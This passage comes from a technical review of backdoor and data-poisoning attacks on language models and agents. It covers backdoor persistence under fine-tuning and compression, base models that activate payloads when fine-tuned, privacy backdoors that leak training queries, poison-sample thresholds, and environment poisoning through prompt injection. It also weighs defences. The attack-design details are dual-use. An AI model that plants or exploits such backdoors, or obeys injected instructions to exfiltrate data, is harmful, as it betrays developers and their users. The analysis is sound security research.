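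The SteerEdit study shows the same pattern and helps to explain it by comparing SteerEdit with other methods, including ROME, a 2022 method for changing single facts in a model. On one benchmark of harmful requests, ROME raised the share that the older Llama-2 answered from 5.7% to 64.2% when the trigger was present, but raised the share for the newer Qwen2.5 only from 11.1% to 13.2%. SteerEdit reached 80.4% on Llama-2 and 67.3% on Qwen2.5, so Qwen2.5 evidently resisted ROME but not SteerEdit. Lazarus also worked on three models from 2026. The finding of Li and colleagues is therefore a good reason to doubt that a given published attack will work on a given model, as Tanveer's ten failures in 18 attempts also suggest, but it is weak evidence that modern models resist editing in general.

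Li and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor planted in one language would work in others. Earlier research had reported almost perfect transfer in larger models, but transfer failed completely in their models, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters. A backdoor planted in one language in such a small model may therefore affect only users who write in that language. But they found no steady relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability, so it would be unwise to treat small models as safe.

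### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Whether enough clean training will remove a backdoor depends on how the clean examples affect the weights that the backdoor uses, and a short calculation makes this precise.

Let B be the loss on the backdoor, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. Let C be the loss on the victim's clean data. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇C, where ∇C, the gradient, records how quickly C changes with each weight. To a first approximation, that step changes the backdoor's loss by

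ΔB ≈ −η(∇B·∇C)

The effect of fine-tuning on the backdoor depends on the product ∇B·∇C, where B is the backdoor loss and C is the loss on the user's clean data. If the product is negative, B rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is close to zero, the backdoor stays as it was, and if it is positive, the user's training strengthens the backdoor. The number of clean examples matters only if the product differs from zero.

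*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) used this relationship and established the threat for language models that users fine-tune themselves. Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors in models that users would later train to classify text, for example as spam or as toxic. During planting, they penalised changes for which the product was negative, so that the user's later training would be less likely to undo them. Their attacker therefore had to know the victim's data or have similar data.

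Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested backdoors in models that produce text, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave another. The backdoors survived three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and training on prompts that testers had chosen to provoke bad behaviour. They were most persistent in the largest models. Safety training tries to improve a model's conduct in general, whereas an ordinary customer fine-tunes a model for a new task, which might disturb a backdoor more or less than safety training does.

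Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor that made an agent send confidential data to the attacker, and then fine-tuned the model on clean data as an unsuspecting developer would. One test used tau-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that an agent solves with software tools. They planted the backdoor with retail examples and then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean airline examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90%. The other test used WebArena, in which agents carry out tasks on websites. The clean data came from the same collection that they had poisoned, with the malicious examples removed, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The models also got better at their tasks at first, so the clean training was having some effect.

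These results are strong, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Each of the airline datasets contained only 70 examples of airline work, and the rest were general examples of using tools. A customer with thousands of examples from their own business might change the model more. Boisvert and colleagues also planted strong backdoors, using a poisoning rate of 50% for tau-Bench and 25% for WebArena, although 5% was enough for an attack success rate of 99.7% on tau-Bench. Such high rates are realistic for someone who publishes a checkpoint, because they choose the rate themselves, but the experiments don't show how long a weaker backdoor would last.

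Boisvert and colleagues took a model with only 5% poisoning and used reinforcement learning to train it on 200 clean shop tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes through the tasks, its task success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its attack success rate had gone from 99.7% to 99.6%. The repair stage in *Kerkoporta* gave a similar result for the larger model, whose attack success rate went from 84.1% to 83.8% in 22 training steps. The attacker did this training, but a victim might well use the same method. Hu and colleagues found that even backdoors from pretraining can survive several kinds of clean training.

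The clean data in Boisvert and colleagues' tests never contained the trigger, so the model never received a correction for what it did when the trigger was present. This fits with their result on tau-Bench, where the attack success rate stayed above 90% even with five times as many clean examples.

### When the victim's data contain the trigger

If the trigger appears in the victim's own supervised fine-tuning data, those examples show the model ordinary behaviour after the trigger. Training on them makes that behaviour more probable and the payload less probable, which corresponds to a negative product in the formula above.

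Some indirect evidence suggests that a modest number of such examples can work. To make one version of their backdoor ignore the trigger outside Claude Code, Syros and colleagues included training examples in which the trigger appeared without Claude Code's special tool and the agent carried on as normal. The attacker supplied these examples while planting the backdoor, and a victim who added them later might need more. But the examples show that a model can learn to ignore a trigger in the circumstances its training examples cover.

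Reinforcement learning is different, because only the reward can correct the model. Both Boisvert and colleagues and Syros and colleagues used a method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. In the version that Syros and colleagues describe, training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the trigger appears in a task and four of eight attempts produce the payload. If the payload deletes the agent's working files, those four attempts fail and score 0, while the other four score 1. The average is 0.5, so the attempts with the payload get an advantage of −0.5 and training discourages them. If the payload instead quietly copies a password while the task continues, all eight attempts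 can score 1. Every advantage is then 0, and training leaves the backdoor unchanged.

The attacker's choice of payload therefore affects whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues also tried a payload that sent the agent to a website the attacker chose. The agent went there in 69% of triggered tasks, but then completed only 5% of its tasks. If a victim's training tasks happened to contain that trigger, training would penalise the payload without the victim knowing about it. A payload that steals data lets the agent finish its task, so it is not penalised in this way unless the reward also checks for unwanted actions.

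The effect of the trigger's frequency also depends on the victim's method. If the victim uses supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, a common phrase is risky for the attacker because the victim's data may contain it, and training may then remove the payload. A rare phrase is safer but seldom activates the backdoor. If the victim uses reinforcement learning, a common phrase may not hurt the attacker, and the attacker in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* prefers one. An attacker who has published a checkpoint cannot know which method a given victim will use, and many victims use both.

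### Whether edited weights survive

Boisvert and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning on backdoors planted by training. The main experiments on Lazarus, SteerEdit and the agents' edits in *TrojanMaxxing* do not fine-tune the altered checkpoint, but the structure of the edits gives some idea of what fine-tuning would do.

The formula for a neuron's activation suggests that clean data would have little direct effect on Lazarus. On clean inputs, g·h is strongly negative, so s(g·h) and its slope are both almost zero. The gradient for each of the neuron's three lists of weights contains one of these two factors, so it is almost zero too. This protection is imperfect because Adam, the most widely used training algorithm, adjusts the size of its steps for each weight and can turn a very small gradient into a step of ordinary size.

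Changes to the rest of the model are probably the larger threat to Lazarus. The edited neurons sit in the final layers' last feed-forward block and take as input an internal state computed by all the earlier layers. If fine-tuning changes those layers, the trigger may produce a different state from the one the attacker fitted the neurons to respond to. SteerEdit has the same weakness, because its condition ΔK₀ = 0 holds for the internal values of the original model, and fine-tuning may change both the clean values and the trigger's values. The backdoor could then fail, or it could begin to affect ordinary inputs, where the customer might notice it. Light training with a small adapter is less likely to cause such shifts than long training of every weight. An attacker who edits weights can't yet rely on the survival rates Boisvert and colleagues measured.

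There is more evidence on compression, but it is mixed. Tanveer's edits lost their complete payloads when he rounded the weights to 8 bits. Dabholkar and colleagues compressed their edited models to 8 and 4 bits and tested each on 50 samples. Opus's edited version of ShieldGemma 2 kept an attack success rate of 100% at both levels and still judged clean images almost exactly as the unedited model did. QwenGuard, another moderation model, lost its backdoor at 8 bits but also gave unusable answers to nearly all clean inputs, whichever agent had edited it. The unedited QwenGuard did not have this problem, so the edits must have caused it.

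One likely reason some edited models were less affected by 4-bit quantization than by 8-bit is that an edit can contain a few very large weights. The 8-bit method scales a whole row of a weight matrix by its largest entry, so a single huge weight can cause other weights in that row to round to zero. The 4-bit method scales small blocks separately, which limits the damage.

One result in Dabholkar and colleagues' paper doesn't fit their conclusion that compression either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model. When compressed to 4 bits, the version of QwenGuard that Opus had edited lost its backdoor completely and still matched the unedited model on 98% of clean inputs. A customer who compressed that model to 4 bits would have removed the backdoor by accident. An attacker can avoid this uncertainty by compressing the model first, checking that the backdoor still works, and uploading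 the compressed version, which many users look for anyway.

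## Base models that react to being fine-tuned

In the attacks described so far, the backdoor has to survive the user's fine-tuning. An attacker can also prepare a model so that fine-tuning itself activates the payload. The checkpoint behaves normally until then, whatever a tester types, and the attacker never has to deliver a trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues call this a finetuning-activated adversarial behaviour. A related group of attacks makes the model store the user's private training data during fine-tuning, in a form that the attacker can later read.

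### Three losses

The earlier formula for the effect of clean training, ΔB ≈ −η(∇B·∇C), shows what the attacker needs. An ordinary backdoor survives if the product is close to zero. For fine-tuning to switch a payload on, the product has to be positive for many kinds of clean data, so that the user's own training steps make the payload more likely. Gloaguen and colleagues search for such weights by training the model to reduce a sum of three losses:

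L(θ) = a·R(θ) + b·M(F(θ)) + c·M(θ + ε)

Here θ is the set of weights the attacker will publish. R measures how far the model's replies differ from a clean model's, and M is low when the model misbehaves in the way the attacker chose. F(θ) is the set of weights after simulated fine-tuning, ε is random noise, and a, b and c set the balance between the terms.

The disguise term, R(θ), makes the published model look normal. An ordinary backdoor stays hidden only as long as testers fail to find the trigger, but this one does not rely on that because no input produces the payload before fine-tuning. The strength of the disguise term must be set carefully. In one test, where the payload was refusing ordinary questions, Phi-2 with a weak disguise term refused 95.8% of them before any fine-tuning, which anyone would have noticed. With a strong term, it refused only 22.5% even after fine-tuning on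 mathematics. A setting in between gave 5.0% before fine-tuning and 83.4% after.

The simulation term, M(F(θ)), makes the payload appear after fine-tuning. At each step of the attack, the attacker copies the model, fine-tunes the copy briefly on harmless examples and measures how much the copy misbehaves. The attacker then calculates the update that would make the copy misbehave more and applies it to the original. The attack therefore doesn't assume that somebody will put a trigger into the model's input. The simulation term is essential to the attack, since without it an advertising payload appeared in only 0.2% of replies after fine-tuning.

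The noise term, M(θ + ε), trains the model to misbehave after small random changes to its weights. A simulated run covers only one way of fine-tuning, and the noise stands in for the others, so the attacker no longer has to guess the user's settings. Adding the noise term raised the advertising rate in Llama-3.2-1B from 10.8% to 43.6% after fine-tuning on medical questions and from 5.6% to 12.7% after fine-tuning on code.

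The attacker does not need to know the user's data either, and knowing it seems to make the attack weaker. When Gloaguen and colleagues simulated fine-tuning on a specialised dataset, the attack was least effective against users who then fine-tuned on that same dataset. Simulating with general instructions worked best. This attack assumes much less than the one Kurita and colleagues described in 2020, which required the victim's data or something similar.

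The attack takes a lot of computing time because each step includes a whole simulated fine-tuning run. Simulating a single step of fine-tuning took little compute but had almost no effect. Simulating 50 steps took about three and a half hours for the model with 1 billion parameters. The computing time limited these experiments to models with at most 3 billion parameters.

### Large effects on some datasets and none on others

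In the main experiments, users fine-tuned the attacked models for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets. The figures are the percentage of replies containing an advertisement or of harmful requests the model answered.

| Model and payload | Before tuning | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, advertising | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
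| Llama-3.2-1B, advertising | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful answers | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, harmful answers | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

The advertising attack failed completely when the model was fine-tuned on general instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that such data counteract the attack by teaching the model to answer everyday questions without advertisements. But the attacker had also simulated fine-tuning on general instructions, and the attack tends to be weakest on the dataset it simulated, so either effect could explain the failure. A business that fine-tunes on its own specialised data gets no protection from the first effect and probably none from the second.

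In the control in the last row, fine-tuning on harmless code raised the ordinary model's rate of harmful answers from 4.4% to 42.7% without any attack, the safety alignment drift described earlier. Compared with this control, the attack added about 47 percentage points after fine-tuning on code, and about 70 after mathematics or medical questions. Fine-tuning on these datasets also does little to counteract the payload, because they rarely contain refusals.

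### How far the attack depends on the user's settings

Gloaguen and colleagues' own tests on Llama-3.2-1B support a narrower claim than the one they make, which is that their attack is strongly robust to the user's choices. Each figure below is the percentage of replies containing an advertisement, averaged over five runs.

| Change to the user's settings | Medical questions | Code | Mathematics |
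|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| Small steps at first (warm-up) | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| LoRA adapter | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| One fifth of the learning rate | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The settings in the first row are close to the defaults of a popular training library. Long training only weakens the attack, while doubling the learning rate nearly removes it. LoRA, which people with limited computing power usually choose, cuts the attack's success rate by about four fifths or more. Since the ordinary model almost never advertises, even a 4% rate is a real effect and might be enough for an advertiser. An attacker who wanted dependable results would need users to keep the defaults.

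Another of their tests casts some doubt on whether users would keep these fine-tuning settings. To check that their fine-tuning was realistic, they applied it to four clean models and measured each on a benchmark related to the data. Nine of the 16 scores fell. Fine-tuning on code made all four models worse at coding, and Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 56.7% to 34.8%. They take these changes as evidence that the fine-tuning really altered the models. However, a customer whose coding model gets worse will probably change the settings and try again, and most of the setting changes in the table weaken the attack.

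### Whether a user would notice

The attack lowers the published model's benchmark scores before anyone fine-tunes it. Phi-2 with the advertising payload fell from 76.3% to 66.5% on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 56.7% to 51.3% on school mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B with the harmful-answer payload fell from 68.5% to 56.4% on school mathematics and from 56.7% to 42.7% on coding, although it gained on ARC. Gloaguen and colleagues consider a score acceptable if it is at least 85% of the original, and Llama's mathematics and coding scores are both below that threshold.

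A user can see the damage only by comparing the model with its clean original. An attacker can avoid that comparison by presenting the model as new work instead of re-uploading it as Llama. The researchers also built a version that was good at Galician, a language in which most models are weak. It scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, against 42% for a comparison model without the Galician training, which gives Galician speakers a reason to choose it. After it was fine-tuned on medical questions, 92.3% of its replies contained advertising.

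A user who tests the tuned model on everyday questions would find the advertising quickly. If 47.2% of replies contain an advertisement, the probability of seeing at least one in ten replies is 1 − 0.528^10, or 99.8%. But a user who has tuned a model for code may run only coding tests, which might never produce a reply with room for an advertisement. The loss of refusals is easy to measure, but ordinary fine-tuning causes it too, so the user might repair the refusals without suspecting the base model.

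Before fine-tuning, a user can also test a model with little compute by compressing a copy or adding noise to its weights and seeing how it behaves. Compressing the attacked Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits raised its advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, higher than fine-tuning did, but compressing it to 8 bits had no such effect. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99.1%, and noise exposed the payload even in a version trained without the noise term. This sensitivity also makes the attack harder to hide, since many people run 4-bit copies and would see the advertisements without fine-tuning anything.

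All these tests become much less useful if the payload also requires a keyword in the input. Gloaguen and colleagues built a version of Llama-3.2-1B that behaved normally before fine-tuning, even when the prompt contained the keyword. After fine-tuning, it advertised in 40.1% to 68.1% of replies to prompts with the keyword and at most 0.4% of replies to other prompts. A tester would find nothing in the published model and would need to guess the keyword to find the backdoor in the tuned one. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because fine-tuning creates an ordinary backdoor that did not work in the model the user vetted.

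### Larger models and agents

Later work has partly settled whether the attack works above 3 billion parameters. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on OLMo-3-7B. That model answered none of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning on mathematics and 82.5% afterwards. Qwen3-4B went from 0% to 61.5%, while the clean version of Qwen3-4B went from 0.5% to 9.5%, so the attack accounts for most of the rise.

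They also adapted the method to agents. The attacker pairs each situation with a safe action and a harmful one, then trains the model to prefer the safe action when published and the harmful one after someone fine-tunes it. They planted three harmful behaviours in one model at once: cybercrime, disinformation and fraud. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary examples of tool use, Granite-4.2-8B took the harmful action in 97.3% of test cases, up from 0.3%. For two models that operate a computer by looking at its screen, the rate rose from about 10% to between 82% and 88%.

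The behaviour spread to situations the attacker had not trained on. On a separate benchmark with different tools, Granite's rate rose from 26.0% to 83.0%. A starting rate of 26.0% is high enough that a careful tester might already have had doubts about the model.

These agent results assume more than the advertising results do. The main tests for language agents come from InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections, and fine-tuning makes the agent obey them. To exploit this, an attacker would probably have to place injections where the victim's agent will find them, which requires some route to the running system.

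The disguise term also helps the defender. The attacker has to keep the published model's refusals and safe actions intact, so a user can record them before fine-tuning and penalise training steps that would weaken them. Lee and colleagues did this with 50 recorded examples per model, which held harmful answers to at most 2.0% in the text models and harmful actions to at most 14.2% in the agents. The user has to apply the defence during fine-tuning, without knowing whether the base model is compromised.

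### Compression as the switch

Quantization can activate a payload more predictably than fine-tuning can, because the attacker can calculate in advance what rounding will do. Rounding maps a range of weights to one stored value. If the stored values are tenths, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can first plant a payload in the model and then train it out of the full-precision version, while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. The published file then behaves normally, but the payload returns when the model is quantized. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) follows this sequence. *Mind the Gap* (2025) showed that such attacks also work on GGUF, a common file format for running compressed models on personal computers. The attack succeeded on three models and nine of the format's data types, and one altered model could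 target all the types at once.

The attacker has to know the user's compression method, or cover the likely ones, but needs to know nothing about the user's data. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an insider who knows the method from an outsider who has to hope that the payload also works with other methods. Its attacker also depends on the customer testing the model at full precision and compressing it afterwards. That assumption fails if the customer tests the compressed file that will run. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) notes that attacks of this kind usually assume control of either the full base weights or the compression process. An attacker who relies on fine-tuning as the trigger has no comparable certainty, because they cannot calculate a stranger's training run in advance.

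### Weights that store the user's data

An attacker can also build a base model whose weights leak the data a user fine-tunes it on. This attack, called a privacy backdoor, needs no malicious code in the training software, so an engineer who read all the code would find nothing wrong.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how ordinary training can write an example into a model's weights. Consider a single unit that receives an input x and computes

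h = max(0, w·x + b)

where w is a list of weights and b is one more number. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with h. If the unit is active, a training step with learning rate η changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, the user's training example. Suppose x is (0.2, 0.5), g is 40 and η is 0.1. Then w changes by (−0.8, −2) and b changes by −4, and the division returns (0.2, 0.5). The attacker knows the original values of w and b, so reading the tuned model's weights is enough.

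Thousands of later training steps would normally corrupt the captured example, so Feng and Tramèr designed each unit to shut off after its first capture. They set up the rest of the network so that the gradient g is usually large and positive, which lowers w and b so far that the unit never activates again. This fails if the model happens to classify the captured example correctly, because g is then negative and the unit can still activate. With C categories, that happens about one time in C.

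The attack recovered dozens of training examples from image models and from BERT, an early language model, including nearly complete questions. It worked only when the user fine-tuned every weight for a classification task and the attacker could read the tuned weights. The traps took up part of the network and lowered its accuracy, and the published results come only from runs in which training did not collapse.

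An attacker who could only send queries could recover whole examples only from very simple models. But such an attacker could still learn with certainty whether a chosen record had been in the training data, which matters if the data are, say, a clinic's patient files. Another paper from the same month, also called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), focused on membership and found that poisoning the base model makes it easier to tell whether a record was in the training data, for several common types of model. It recommends that developers publish checksums so that users can detect an altered re-upload.

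### Extracting fine-tuning data by asking for it

In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed the most restrictive of these conditions. Their attacker publishes a chat model, waits for a company to fine-tune it and offer it to the public, and recovers the company's training queries by sending the tuned model ordinary messages.

The supervised fine-tuning described earlier computes the loss only on the response, but several popular training frameworks also include the query, the user's side of each example, by default. The model therefore learns to predict the queries too and memorises many of them. This is normally hard to exploit, because a deployed chat model writes responses and outsiders cannot make it continue a user's message. To get around this, the attacker trains the base model before publishing it to reply to a special instruction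 by repeating queries from its training data. The model learns to associate the instruction with whatever queries it has memorised. After a company fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the company's queries, even though the attacker has never seen them.

The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of either general instructions or financial questions. In the best realistic case, where the attacker did not know how the queries began, the attack recovered 76.3% of them word for word. It recovered 94.9% when the attacker knew all the opening words and how many queries began with each. Larger models generally leaked more. The backdoor did not lower the models' scores on general benchmarks, so a customer comparing models would have had no reason to reject them.

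Those percentages measure how many of the company's queries appear somewhere in the output, not how much of the output is genuine. Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy with a match ratio, which is twice the length of the correct opening stretch divided by the combined length of the real query and the reply. If both are 20 tokens long and only the first ten match, the ratio is 2 × 10/40, or 50%. Average ratios were roughly 20% to 50%, so the attacker receives many replies that begin correctly and then continue with made-up text. Memorised text tends to recur, which helps the attacker pick out the real queries.

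The attack recovers queries but not responses. The attacker can still get good responses by giving the stolen queries to another strong model. The queries may also be more sensitive than the responses, if they come from customers or reveal what a company is working on.

### What the extraction attack assumes

The attacker has to be able to query the deployed model, which advertising and harmful-answer payloads do not require. An outside attacker therefore cannot use this attack on a company that keeps its tuned model internal, even if the base model is compromised. The attacker also has to know which deployed models were built on the compromised base. Companies often name their base model. Zhang and colleagues show that when they do not, a second backdoor can identify it by giving a fixed reply to a meaningless message. Two tuned models gave that reply 99% and 81% of the time.

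The number of replies the attacker needs is a further obstacle. In the realistic setting, the attacker tried between 50 and 300 common opening words and collected 2,000 replies for each one that seemed to fit, or as many as 100,000 replies with 50 words and 600,000 with 300. The 94.9% result used 200 replies for every training example, or about a million in total. A company that limits or monitors its users would have a fair chance of noticing. But 15,000 replies from one model with 7 billion parameters were enough to recover 39.6% of the training queries, compared with 5.0% from a model without the backdoor.

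The victim's training settings matter as much as the attacker's access. When the researchers left the queries out of the loss, the average match ratio fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for a model without the backdoor that was trained with the queries in the loss. In one series of tests, the ratio rose from 10.5% after one pass through the data to 62.9% after ten. LoRA and 8-bit compression made little difference, so a choice that greatly weakens the advertising attack does little against this one.

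Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tried is satisfactory. That is too pessimistic given their own result on leaving queries out of the loss, but it is fairer to the other defences. In one of these, a customer asks the model for its training data and checks whether it repeats the data suspiciously well. This exposed a backdoor whose instruction was in plain English. But an attacker can use a meaningless phrase instead, and the backdoored model then did barely better than an ordinary one when asked in plain English.

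They also tried differential privacy, which limits each example's influence on training and adds noise to hide what remains. Smaller values of its parameter, ε, give more protection. Even at ε = 100, a very weak setting, the average match ratio fell from 50.9% to 1.3%, but the model's accuracy on a mathematics test also fell, from 14.0% to 4.6%. Feng and Tramèr had found that values of ε above about 8 are unsafe when the base model is malicious. The two results are compatible, because noise that stops an attacker from copying out thousands of queries may still let the attacker learn whether a single chosen record was present. For a company worried mainly about bulk copying, leaving the queries out of the loss is simpler and adds no noise to the training.

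## Poisoned data: an attacker who never touches the model

An attacker who can only add examples to somebody else's training data cannot train, test or repair the model before anyone else sees it, as an attacker who publishes a checkpoint can. The victim chooses the model, the rest of the data and the settings, and the victim's own training run plants the backdoor. But the attacker doesn't need access to the weights or an account on a model-sharing site, and sometimes needs no contact with the victim. Whether the attack is practical depends first on how many examples it takes.

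### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. An attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens to reach 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the percentage is the right measure. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

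The payload was gibberish, which is easy to measure because random text has a very high perplexity. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn, and the two effects seem roughly to cancel.

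Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then fitted a formula to the attack success rate s:

s = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the exponent of n shrinks towards zero, so the size of the dataset soon has little effect. With 10 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 19% in a dataset of 1,000 and 7% in one of 100,000. With 30, the rates are 80% and 76%. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one summarizes their tests and is not a general law.

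They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more than the size of the dataset. At the highest rate they tried, 20 poisoned examples were enough, and at the lowest it took 90. The victim chooses the learning rate, so an attacker cannot know exactly how many examples are needed.

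The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a given backdoor is near-constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it differs between backdoors. Boisvert and colleagues simulated a data supplier who sells recordings of an agent at work, some of which show the agent sending private data to the supplier's server after the trigger. On tau-Bench, with about 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones gave an attack success rate of 0%, 80 gave 1.02%, and 100 gave 97.13%. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents that make hidden calls to software tools, found a higher threshold. It counts a backdoor as planted if it works in at least 90% of triggered tests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, and success became common only from about 1,000.

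| Payload | Where the poison was | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining data | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Answers in German | Fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 gave over 80% |
| Sends customer data to the attacker | Fine-tuning data, tau-Bench | 40 gave 0%, 80 gave 1.02%, 100 gave 97.13% |
| Sends the user's goal to the attacker | Fine-tuning data, WebArena | 225 was the fewest with any success, 454 gave 99.1% |
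| Hidden tool call | Fine-tuning data for agents | Under 750 failed, about 1,000 often worked |

The sharp thresholds are a problem for the attacker, who has to choose the number of poisoned examples before the victim trains and never sees the result. In *SilentCall*, runs near the threshold succeeded or failed depending on the random seed. The attacker can contribute more than the minimum to make success more likely, but this can expose the backdoor. Most backdoors in that study stayed inactive on untriggered prompts as long as the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones. Beyond that point, the payload could start to appear without the trigger, where the victim would notice it.

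The threshold also depends on the victim's model and the attacker's trigger. With 200 poisoned examples on tau-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues had a success rate of 47.0% on a 3-billion-parameter model and more than 99% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On WebArena, at a poisoning rate of 5%, a trigger that read like ordinary text worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked only 8.4%. Rare strings, the triggers people usually imagine, are therefore not always the easiest for a model to learn.

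### Why screening models miss the poison

A careful developer might check bought or collected data before training on it. Boisvert and colleagues ran their datasets through four guardrail models, language models that developers use to flag harmful content. The figures are the percentages of poisoned and clean examples each model flagged.

| Guardrail model | WebArena, poisoned | WebArena, clean | tau-Bench, poisoned | tau-Bench, clean |
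|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.19 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46 | 9.32 | 7.8 | 51.8 |

None of the guardrails is usable as a filter. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged over half of the clean tau-Bench examples because customer-service work is full of addresses and card details. The more basic problem is that an agent may have good reasons to send customer data to another system. Doing so is malicious only when nobody asked for it, and a guardrail that checks one step at a time cannot detect whether anyone did.

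These results apply to general-purpose guardrails, which were not designed to detect poisoned data. In this attack, every poisoned example has to contain the attacker's address, so a developer who listed every outside destination in the data might find it quickly. Boisvert and colleagues did not test this check, and it would not help against a payload without a fixed destination.

### Poisoning the place where data are collected

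Many developers no longer buy recordings of agents at work but generate their own. This seems safer, because no outsider supplies any data. Boisvert and colleagues showed how an outsider can still get poison into the dataset, in an attack they call environment poisoning:

1. The developer sends a strong model, the teacher, to carry out tasks on websites or with software tools, and records everything it sees and does.
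2. The attacker controls one of those pages or tools and has hidden a prompt injection in it.
3. The teacher reads the injection and obeys it, for example by sending a user's details to the attacker's server. The recording now shows the attacker's content followed by the harmful action.
4. The developer filters the recordings for quality. A recording in which the teacher also did its task well can pass.
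5. The developer fine-tunes a smaller model, the student, on what remains. The student learns to respond to the attacker's content with the harmful action.
6. The student goes into use, meets the same content again and repeats the action.

The attacker never sees the dataset and needs no access to the developer's systems. In the web experiment, one model explored while a second inferred what goal its steps might serve, and a third discarded recordings that did not make sense for that goal. Even with this filtering, 1,242 of the roughly 54,000 examples in the dataset (2.3%) were poisoned. The tau-Bench dataset had 200 poisoned examples out of 4,000 (5%). After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 91.65% on WebArena and 100% on tau-Bench.

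In the final test, the trigger was itself a prompt injection, with explicit instructions to do harm that a model might have followed without any poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues therefore measured how often the student obeyed the same injection before and after fine-tuning. The rate rose from 17% to 100% in tau-Bench tests and from 41% to 91.65% in WebArena tests, so the poisoned data evidently made the student much more likely to obey the injection.

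This answers most of the objection. However, the experiment compares the poisoned student with one that had no fine-tuning, and a student fine-tuned on clean recordings would have been a better control. The WebArena student completed 0.6% of its tasks before fine-tuning and about 16% afterwards, and an agent that gets better at using websites may also get better at carrying out injected instructions, even without poison. That is less likely to explain the rise from 17% to 100% on tau-Bench, where task success only about doubled. The experiment also doesn't show that the student would respond to a harmless-looking trigger without the injected instructions. It therefore demonstrates a lasting weakness to one particular injection, which is somewhere between an injection and a full backdoor. The weakness is in the student's weights, so cleaning up the page where the teacher found the injection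 would not remove it.

Environment poisoning can be easier to detect than poison from a data supplier, because the recording contains the injection. AprielGuard flagged 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena examples and none of the clean ones. Filtering with it would have left about 380 poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this would still be enough, since 225 were enough in their earlier test. But 225 was the smallest number that gave any success, and they report no result between that and 454. Their argument is stronger on tau-Bench, where the best guardrail caught only 20.8% of the poisoned examples and also flagged half of the clean ones. Filtering with it would leave 158 poisoned examples, well above the 100 that had given a success rate of 97%.

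### Poison in the pretraining data

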